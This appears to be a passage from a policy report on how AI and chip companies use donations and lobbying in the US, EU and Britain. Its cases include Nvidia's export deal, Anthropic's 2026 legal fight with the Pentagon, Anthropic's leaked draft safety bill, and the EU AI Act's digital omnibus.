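The timing of the decisions matches the meetings better than the gifts. Officials ruled against Nvidia soon after both large gifts, while each favourable decision in 2025 came within days of a meeting. But executives ask for meetings when a decision is close, so some of these decisions might have come at the same time without them.

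Huang's argument explains why Trump could defend the sales, but not why he imposed a 25 percent charge on them. If America gains from Chinese dependence on its chips, the charge is self-defeating, because it encourages Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. Trump said he wanted something for the country in return for allowing the sales. Even $5.5 billion would be only about 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue, so the money probably mattered to him more as proof of a good bargain than as income. Huang's access let him make the deal with Trump directly, and Sacks and others already supported him. AMD got the same terms, which suggests that Huang changed a policy more than he won a favour for Nvidia.

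By late 2026 the bargain had brought in little money, and other people were making the decisions. Treasury and security officials wrote the remote access rule, and members of Congress had their own reasons to look tough on China. Trump still helped Huang personally. On 16 November he said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*). Nvidia's board turned Huang down the next day, then reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He also told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with the export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), and the new rule stayed in force.

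## Anthropic: a company in conflict with the administration

Trump helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, eleven days after Huang had resigned. He has shown much less goodwill toward Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and in February 2026 he ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's Claude models. Anthropic had given $50,000 to the inauguration, a twentieth of what most of its rivals or their leaders gave, and it kept asking for rules that the White House was trying to prevent. Among large AI companies, Anthropic is the clearest example of what happens to a firm that does not align with the administration, but it is an imperfect one because it also refused something the Pentagon wanted.

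### Amodei's positions and Sacks's accusation

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for disclosure laws, because Amodei thought the dangers were too unclear for more precise rules. In June 2026 he wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Amodei wanted outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

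By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that research on preventing harm needs time to keep up with the models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, limit how fast AI systems may improve their own successors, and hold models back when safety work falls behind.

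David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already attributed these requests to self-interest. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting startups. Amodei answered a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue. He also listed areas where he agreed with the administration, including much of its AI Action Plan.

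Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state bills. OpenAI had counted 781 of them by March 2025, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Sacks's venture capital firm invests in startups, so he was not a neutral judge of rules that might burden them. But Amodei's answer dealt only with startups. A company can also gain from rules that bind its largest competitors, as SB 53 does.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

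Sacks's accusation had no visible effect on Anthropic's government work, which was going well. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

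Anthropic's terms for military customers had always forbidden two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

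The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that such a supplier creates uncertainty during military operations. The two sides disagreed about very little in practice, since the Pentagon never said it planned either use. But Amodei's objection was that the law might permit them, so a promise to obey the law could not satisfy him.

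On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies in the interest of national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

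The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered all agencies to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon more often gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). On 4 March Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

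OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. It accepted the "all lawful" wording, but said that the contract also referred to existing laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI could run its own technical safeguards. In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its red lines.

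His two complaints are in tension. If OpenAI's safeguards were empty, the Pentagon had found a supplier that would accept what Anthropic had refused. That choice can be explained without politics or Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. five months earlier. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from. Politics is more useful for explaining what the government did beyond changing supplier.

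### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin suspended the measures before her within three weeks, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The two courts' final rulings also differ, as the table shows. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) is the source for the details of the Washington ruling.

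| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it reviewed** | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a designation under a procurement law on sabotage | A designation under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security |
| **What counts as a risk** | An adversary might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
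| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

Lin relied on the government's own words. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin found it hard to reconcile any of this with a real fear of sabotage.

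The judges in Washington thought Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains one. The Pentagon would therefore always depend on Anthropic's choices. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI rules, but found no sign that the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. But she had joined the April order, which named the refused terms as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

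The Pentagon had another reason to distrust Anthropic. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, so the incident is a better explanation for a sharp conversation than for the ban.

Both explanations are partly right, because they account for different measures. The contract terms are enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since Hegseth was demanding the same wording from everyone. They don't explain why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to stop using it, or why contractors had to cut off all business with Anthropic. Lin found that no law allowed Hegseth to order that boycott. Amodei had offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and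 an administration that only wanted different terms would probably have accepted. Instead, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics before officials had finished the paperwork.

Anthropic received its clearance and its $200 million agreement when it had given Trump almost nothing, so it doesn't follow that the company later suffered for failing to give money. The trouble started when it refused a demand and argued about it in public, much as Musk lost Trump's favour over one bill after giving more than anyone. Perhaps a company on better terms with Trump could have refused the same wording and lost only the contract. Nobody knows, because the big suppliers that had given more did not refuse it in public.

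Anthropic's executives estimated that a lasting ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked what the ban meant for them, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a competing model. But Lin's March order stopped most of the damage, and Anthropic's valuation rose while the case went on. Most of its customers are private companies. Nvidia, which needs an export licence to sell its best chips in China, could not have fought the government over that market in the same way.

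Both rulings were in force in early December. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, even when contractors build it into them. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may buy it for unrelated work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

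### Anthropic's political money

Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum. The gift was 400 times what the company had given to the inauguration, and Anthropic barred the group from spending it on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the group's super PAC network, and nobody has reported a similar condition on that gift.

Anthropic may have given the group more since. Sledge cites a Reuters report of 22 July that the company would donate $20 million, two weeks after CNBC reported that the group already had that sum. If this was a second gift, the total is $40 million.

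Anthropic gave money to Public First, which opposes overriding state AI laws without safeguards, when Trump had just signed an order against those laws. It could hardly have expected goodwill from the White House in return. A company paying for protection would have given the money to Trump's super PAC or his ballroom. Conviction would explain the gift well, but a company that expected to gain from the rules Public First wants might also have made it.

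### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have periodically tested companies and their models, and reported any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The companies could have paid the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

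The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, is stricter than Anthropic's draft on the points that matter most. It would require evaluators to be licensed, while Anthropic's draft would only have required them to register. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, while Anthropic's draft would have made the government convince a judge first. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might even have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now, because a law that lists when officials may block a model could lead courts to conclude that they may not do so in any other case. He also fears that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act.

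Anthropic had an unusually good reason to want a judge involved. Seven weeks earlier, Lin had ruled that the government had used its security powers to punish the company for speaking. A Commerce Secretary who could suspend models without going to court could also use that power against a critic. But Anthropic does not seem to have defended the draft on these grounds, and they would not justify the high threshold for harm or the unlicensed evaluators.

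The draft's wording on state laws is harder to defend. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and even then it had asked for a "surgical" override. The draft's override was much wider. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A spokesperson still described the bill as the same sensible policies the company had been advocating since June.

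Amodei went further in early December, in a post that 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. He wrote that Anthropic should not have presented its ideas as a nearly finished bill and that the override was too broad. He said the company would support the five elements in his November essay, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states could exceed. That is close to the position Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had reached in November.

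This could have been careless drafting, as Amodei says. But a company with lobbyists in Washington knows that the override is the most contested clause in any federal AI bill, and the mistake favoured the company. Anthropic may also have been offering terms it thought Republicans could accept, since Amodei defends its past lobbying as an effort to get the strictest rules politically possible. Anthropic toughened its position only after safety advocates objected in public.

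### Whether asking for rules can pay

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. The same year, Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of faith and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. Anthropic could be in both groups, supporting AI regulation out of conviction and also standing to gain from it.

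Compliance costs usually burden small firms most. If outside audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $25 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on them, and one with $1 billion would spend 5 percent. But the California and New York laws would exempt a startup with $400 million in revenue from their main duties. Anthropic's most important rivals, such as Google and OpenAI, are also large enough to absorb the expense. Anthropic stands to gain more from forcing those rivals to match the safety work it already does, because it could then continue that work without falling behind.

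Whether a slower race would help Anthropic depends on the type of limit. If Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival and a law makes every company wait six months before using a new model to build the next one, both companies wait and Anthropic keeps its lead. If the law instead caps how capable a model may be, Anthropic reaches the cap first and the rival catches up four months later. Amodei's proposal includes the waiting period, and the critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei made it while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also reports that Altman and Musk reacted favourably, which they might not have done if they thought the plan would keep them behind Anthropic.

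A reputation for responsibility also helps Anthropic hire and sell. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices and that customers sometimes do the same, which he sees as a way to make competitors behave better. A company that only wanted the reputation could ask for strict rules in public and softer ones in private. The draft bill looked like that to its critics, and when it leaked, it damaged the reputation that such a strategy depends on.

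Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows what this decision and Anthropic's other main positions could cost or earn the company.

| Position | Cost to Anthropic | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the two military uses | Up to $200 million from the Pentagon, and billions if the full ban had lasted | Trust of staff and private customers |
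| Cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Goodwill in Washington |
| Waiting periods between models | Slower growth, possibly a large cost | Keeps its lead if rivals must also wait |
| Compulsory testing and outside evaluators | Moderate, and it has already let evaluators in | Rivals have to pay too |
| Disclosure laws such as SB 53 | Very little, since it already publishes safety plans | Rivals cannot cut back on safety to catch up |
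| Tight limits on chip exports to China | Very little | Weaker Chinese competitors, and more chips for American buyers |
| The October draft's high bar for blocking a model and its override of state laws | None | Fewer delays and fewer state rules |

The refusal in February is the best evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts its principles before its income. Hegseth had told Amodei what would happen if he refused, and a year of the contract was worth at most about $100 million, a small fraction of what the company stood to lose from the ban. Accepting the terms would have been cheaper, unless Amodei was confident that a court would step in or thought that giving way would drive out his researchers. Most of Anthropic's other requests cost it little or would cost its competitors as much, so either concern or profit could explain them.

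## The European Union and Britain

American AI companies also lobby governments abroad, where they have far fewer ways to give politicians money. Voters do not elect the members of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and pass the laws. A Europe-wide political party may accept at most €18,000 a year from one donor. National parties follow national rules, and France has banned gifts from companies since 1995. Nobody has built a European equivalent of Leading the Future or Fairshake. Gifts to European candidates are therefore unlikely to be the reason when AI companies get what they want in Brussels.

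### Lobbying budgets in Brussels

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimate that the technology industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU. That is up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The groups added up what companies and trade associations declare in the EU's Transparency Register. Most declare a range instead of an exact sum, and the groups counted the bottom of each range (*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*).

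That method should produce a low estimate, but only if the declarations are honest. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers 189 companies and associations from all industries that declared €1 million or more, and found at least 16 sums that seemed implausibly high. LobbyControl also suspects that some large lobby groups declare too little. Companies pay fees to associations that declare their own budgets, so some money may be counted twice. Consumer prices in the EU rose by more than a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so the 55 percent increase is about 27 percent in real terms.

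Meta has the largest EU lobbying budget among technology companies, at about €10 million, followed by Amazon at €9 million, Apple at €8 million and Microsoft at €7 million. Google declares €4.5 million. Meta's EU budget is less than half of what it spends on federal lobbying in the United States.

*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of meetings with Commission officials and members of Parliament since the 2024 European election. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company. This is partly because the three face special EU rules for the largest platforms and so have more to discuss than most firms. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) counts only meetings with the Commission and lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic among the American companies with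 the most. Anthropic evidently kept its access in Brussels despite its quarrel with Trump.

### The rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document the models and summarise the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These are presumed to be models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

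Mistral, a Paris company that develops AI models, fought this chapter before any American company did so with comparable success. It was a few months old when France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral had lobbied for a similar approach. One of its advisers and early shareholders was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. France's ethics authority had restricted his dealings with former colleagues, and he has denied any conflict of interest.

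The final law contained binding duties anyway, but it exempted open models below the highest tier from some of them, which suited Mistral because it gave away some of its models. O's case looks like the revolving door that *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists among the mechanisms of capture. But he had already promoted French startups as a minister, and the French government had its own reasons to want a national rival to OpenAI. President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers in February 2025 to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The political scientist Charles Thibout, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), thinks a friendship like the one between Macron and Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch can give a company a privileged channel to officials. Mensch's access to Macron resembles Jensen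 Huang's to Trump, though nobody has reported a gift in Mensch's case.

The EU left the details of the duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in February 2025 that a draft was a step in the wrong direction, and Meta called the code's demands unworkable. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code. The experts narrowed the code while drafting it. They moved discrimination off the list of risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess, leaving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They kept the requirement for outside testing, with exceptions.

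OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that official technical standards would.

A week before the experts published the code, Mistral joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and dozens of other European companies in asking the Commission to suspend the rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. Mistral then signed the code almost as soon as it was published. A company that mainly wanted to reduce its costs would do both, preferring a delay but taking the simplest route to compliance if it could not get one. The Commission refused the delay for general-purpose models, and their developers' duties began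 on 2 August 2025. The 2026 amendments did not suspend or postpone those duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026).

### The digital omnibus

The companies did better with the rules on high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a pair of bills that would amend the AI Act and the EU's data protection laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's wording with the industry's written requests. The table also shows what has happened since.

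| Request | Who asked | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until a year after technical standards are ready | DigitalEurope, a trade group | Delay of up to 16 months | Adopted. The rules start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Pause the AI Act as a whole | Meta | Not included | Duties on general-purpose models remain in force |
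| Drop public registration for systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, another trade group | Included | Member states' governments agreed in March 2026 to keep registration |
| Let developers rely on "legitimate interest", not consent, to train AI on personal data | DigitalEurope and the trade group CCIA | Included, with a right to object | Still contested in late October 2026 |

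The delay of the high-risk rules is the clearest case of a law matching a request. The two campaign groups attribute it to a year of lobbying backed by the Trump administration. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Without the delay, companies would have had to obey the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 with no agreed way of showing that they did. The amendment took effect six days before that date. Given the missing standards, officials might well have proposed a delay even without lobbying.

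The comparison of texts also cannot show who persuaded whom. It shows where the Commission and the industry agreed, and it leaves out most of the requests that failed. The campaigners concede that insurers, more than technology companies, seem to have secured the looser rules on automated decisions. Apple, TikTok and DigitalEurope rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's accusations about their lobbying, and Google and Meta did not respond, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

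The consultation is harder to defend. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops while preparing the omnibus, and LobbyControl found that 114 of the 138 participants came from companies and nine from civil society groups. Officials who hear mostly about a rule's costs will probably underestimate its benefits, even if everything they hear is true.

Businesses were not satisfied with the result. Meta told the Irish government that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital laws. Companies in several industries complained to Politico that the whole simplification drive was too slow (Stan 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

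Legislators also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child abuse. The industry had not requested the ban, which came after users of Musk's Grok chatbot had produced large numbers of such images. Parliament approved the amended law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

The data protection bill is still open to lobbying. One of Parliament's lead negotiators on it, the Finnish member Aura Salla, ran Meta's EU affairs office until 2023. Anti-corruption campaigners wanted her appointment withdrawn because she had not listed that job as a potential conflict of interest (Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). Her experience may be a good reason to choose her, but she should still have declared the job.

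Duffy (2026) writes in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* that Germany and Ireland support the technology industry's campaign against data protection in Europe. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of Google, Meta and Apple and depends heavily on their taxes, much as California depends on the technology industry.

Meta has also courted parties further to the right. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that its lobbyists met members of the European Parliament from hard-right and far-right groups 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, compared with once in the whole previous term. The two organisations see an alliance like the one between technology companies and Trump. A simpler explanation is that these groups won more seats in 2024 and can now give the centre-right a majority without the left, so a lobbyist who wants votes would meet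 them whatever the company's leaders believe.

### Pressure from Washington

Meta executives sought help from US politicians against EU rules. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told the Munich Security Conference that the company would turn to Trump when it felt European regulators were discriminating against it. A week later Zuckerberg urged US senators to push back against laws such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms, according to LobbyControl. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, telling them to show respect or "consider the consequences" (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

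But the EU's turn towards lighter rules began before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness that listed the AI Act and data protection law among the obstacles. Later that year Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to reduce burdens on business. She has since proposed about a dozen omnibus bills, including some on chemicals, farming and defence, which are of little interest to American AI companies, so Trump is unlikely to have caused the whole shift.

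Trump may have influenced the timing of the AI delay. Kroet reported in late October 2025 that the Commission was still saying it was not considering a pause in the AI Act, but it proposed one three weeks later. Trump's threat came before this reversal, but so did the letter from European companies and the second missed deadline for standards. Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly called for a one-year delay the day before the Commission announced its proposal. The proposal did not satisfy the American administration. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

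The effect of the threats is clearer in the enforcement of existing laws. According to LobbyControl, von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. Officials now weigh every large penalty on an American company against the risk of tariffs (The Irish Times, 2026).

The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, weeks after Trump's threat, and Musk's X €120 million in December. The US State Department responded to the pressure on platforms by barring Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

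A fine is a good target for a threat because one person at the top of the Commission can stop it. A new law needs the agreement of Parliament and a large majority of the 27 governments, some of which resent American pressure. Trump faced the same obstacle at home over state AI laws.

Technology companies' gifts in Washington may therefore have helped them in Brussels, but nobody has shown that Trump would have defended Google or Meta less vigorously if they had given him nothing. He has complained about European treatment of American technology companies since his first term, and his threats also protected companies he disliked. The delay to the high-risk rules applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

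### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, writes its own AI rules. Companies that do business there may give any amount to a political party, but each party could spend only about £34 million on the 2024 general election campaign, so very large gifts are less useful than in the United States. Foreigners who are not on the electoral register may not give to parties, but they may fund a policy institute without limit.

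Larry Ellison, the American co-founder of Oracle, has done this on a large scale. Oracle sells databases and rents computing power to AI companies, including OpenAI. Ellison is close to Trump and stood beside him at the White House in January 2025 when OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project. His foundation gave the Tony Blair Institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged another $218 million, according to a September 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman. The total is more than seven times the £34 million cap. The former prime minister's institute grew from about 200 staff to nearly 1,000 and advises governments in over 40 countries.

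Former employees told the reporters that the institute worked closely with Oracle and that some colleagues promoted Oracle's products to governments in poorer countries. The institute denies that its donors set its views or that it lobbies for Oracle.

The institute's advice on data is similar to Ellison's. In February 2025 he told Blair onstage in Dubai that governments should bring all their data together, including health records, so that AI could use it. Within weeks the institute published a paper in which it described Britain's public data as fragmented and urged the government to build a National Data Library. A government that merged its records would need very large databases, and Oracle is one of the few companies that supply them.

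The dates weaken the idea that the money produced the advice. Labour had promised a National Data Library in its June 2024 manifesto. Blair has wanted a national identity scheme for over twenty years, and his government passed a law for one in 2006, long before the donations began. Ellison offered free software for an American identity database in 2001. Both men seem to believe what they say, and Ellison may simply have funded someone who already agreed with him.

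The money can still be harmful. *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study of company-funded think tanks by the Dutch research group SOMO, argues that these organisations may sincerely believe their analysis, but that companies fund them because the analysis generally supports the companies' positions. Ellison did not need to change Blair's opinions if he could pay for several hundred more people to spread them. A policy group that thought governments should keep health records separate would have had much less money to make its case.

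Some of the institute's former staff now work in government. Kirsty Innes, who worked on technology policy at the institute, became an adviser to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, in September 2025. Ministers have not always followed the institute's advice. In April 2025 the institute backed a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but the government retreated from the plan after musicians and writers protested. In September 2025, days after the institute called for digital identity, the government announced a compulsory digital identity scheme for workers, but it dropped the compulsory part in January 2026.

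### British agreements with AI companies and the delayed bill

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 to explore using its models in public services, and another with OpenAI in July. OpenAI said it would consider investing in British data centres and share technical information with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models. Also in July, Google's cloud business agreed to help train up to 100,000 civil servants. Neither memorandum is legally binding or guarantees a contract, but they give the companies regular contact with officials and give ministers investments to announce. Anthropic received much the same terms as OpenAI, so loyalty to Trump was not a condition.

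Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Until then, those companies had let the government test their models voluntarily. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to introduce these rules because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. In June ministers said they would wait to prepare a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

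The delay suited the developers, but it is harder to trace to their lobbying than the changes to California's SB 53, because the British government did not publish successive drafts of the bill or companies' letters about it. The government also had a strong motive of its own for delay. It had promised voters economic growth, had little money to spend and wanted American companies to build data centres. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft, and the two governments signed a technology agreement. Three months later, although Britain had aligned itself with Washington, American officials suspended talks on carrying out the agreement because of disputes over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

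### Outcomes without campaign gifts

The EU and Britain both postponed AI rules, though neither had election spending close to that of American companies and their leaders. Companies can therefore get a delay without funding politicians if a government already worries about growth or losing investment. Some American decisions that favoured the companies might also have happened without the donations.

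Europe is also a test of the protection explanation. The Commission has fined Google more than €10 billion since 2017, so it can hurt American technology companies at least as much as many US agencies can. Yet Google has not paid for a Commission building or settled a personal lawsuit with von der Leyen. EU officials are not allowed to accept such payments and have not asked for them. Gifts on the American scale seem to require officials who are willing to take them, as well as companies that fear the government.

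The profit explanation still holds, because companies asked for changes that would lower their costs and spent heavily on lobbying for them. But their spending does not predict which requests succeeded. Meta, which declares the largest EU lobbying budget of any company, asked for a pause in the whole AI Act and did not get it. Companies did get a narrower delay, which the lack of finished standards could justify to people with no stake in the industry. Persuasion explains these results better than money does, although companies had far more chances to persuade than their critics did.

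## What research can say about whether the money works

The cases so far involve about a dozen companies, and nearly all the large ones gave money to the same president. Political scientists and economists have studied the same questions with larger samples, mostly outside the AI industry. They have found good evidence that gifts help donors get meetings, some evidence that gifts help with decisions about individual companies, and little evidence that gifts change how legislators vote.

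### Meetings

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes the first randomised experiment on whether donors find it easier to see politicians. In the summer of 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its supporters, all of whom had given to political campaigns, about a bill to ban a chemical. The researchers put the offices into groups of three with similar members. One office in each group, chosen at random, received an email offering a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, except that it called the supporters "local constituents".

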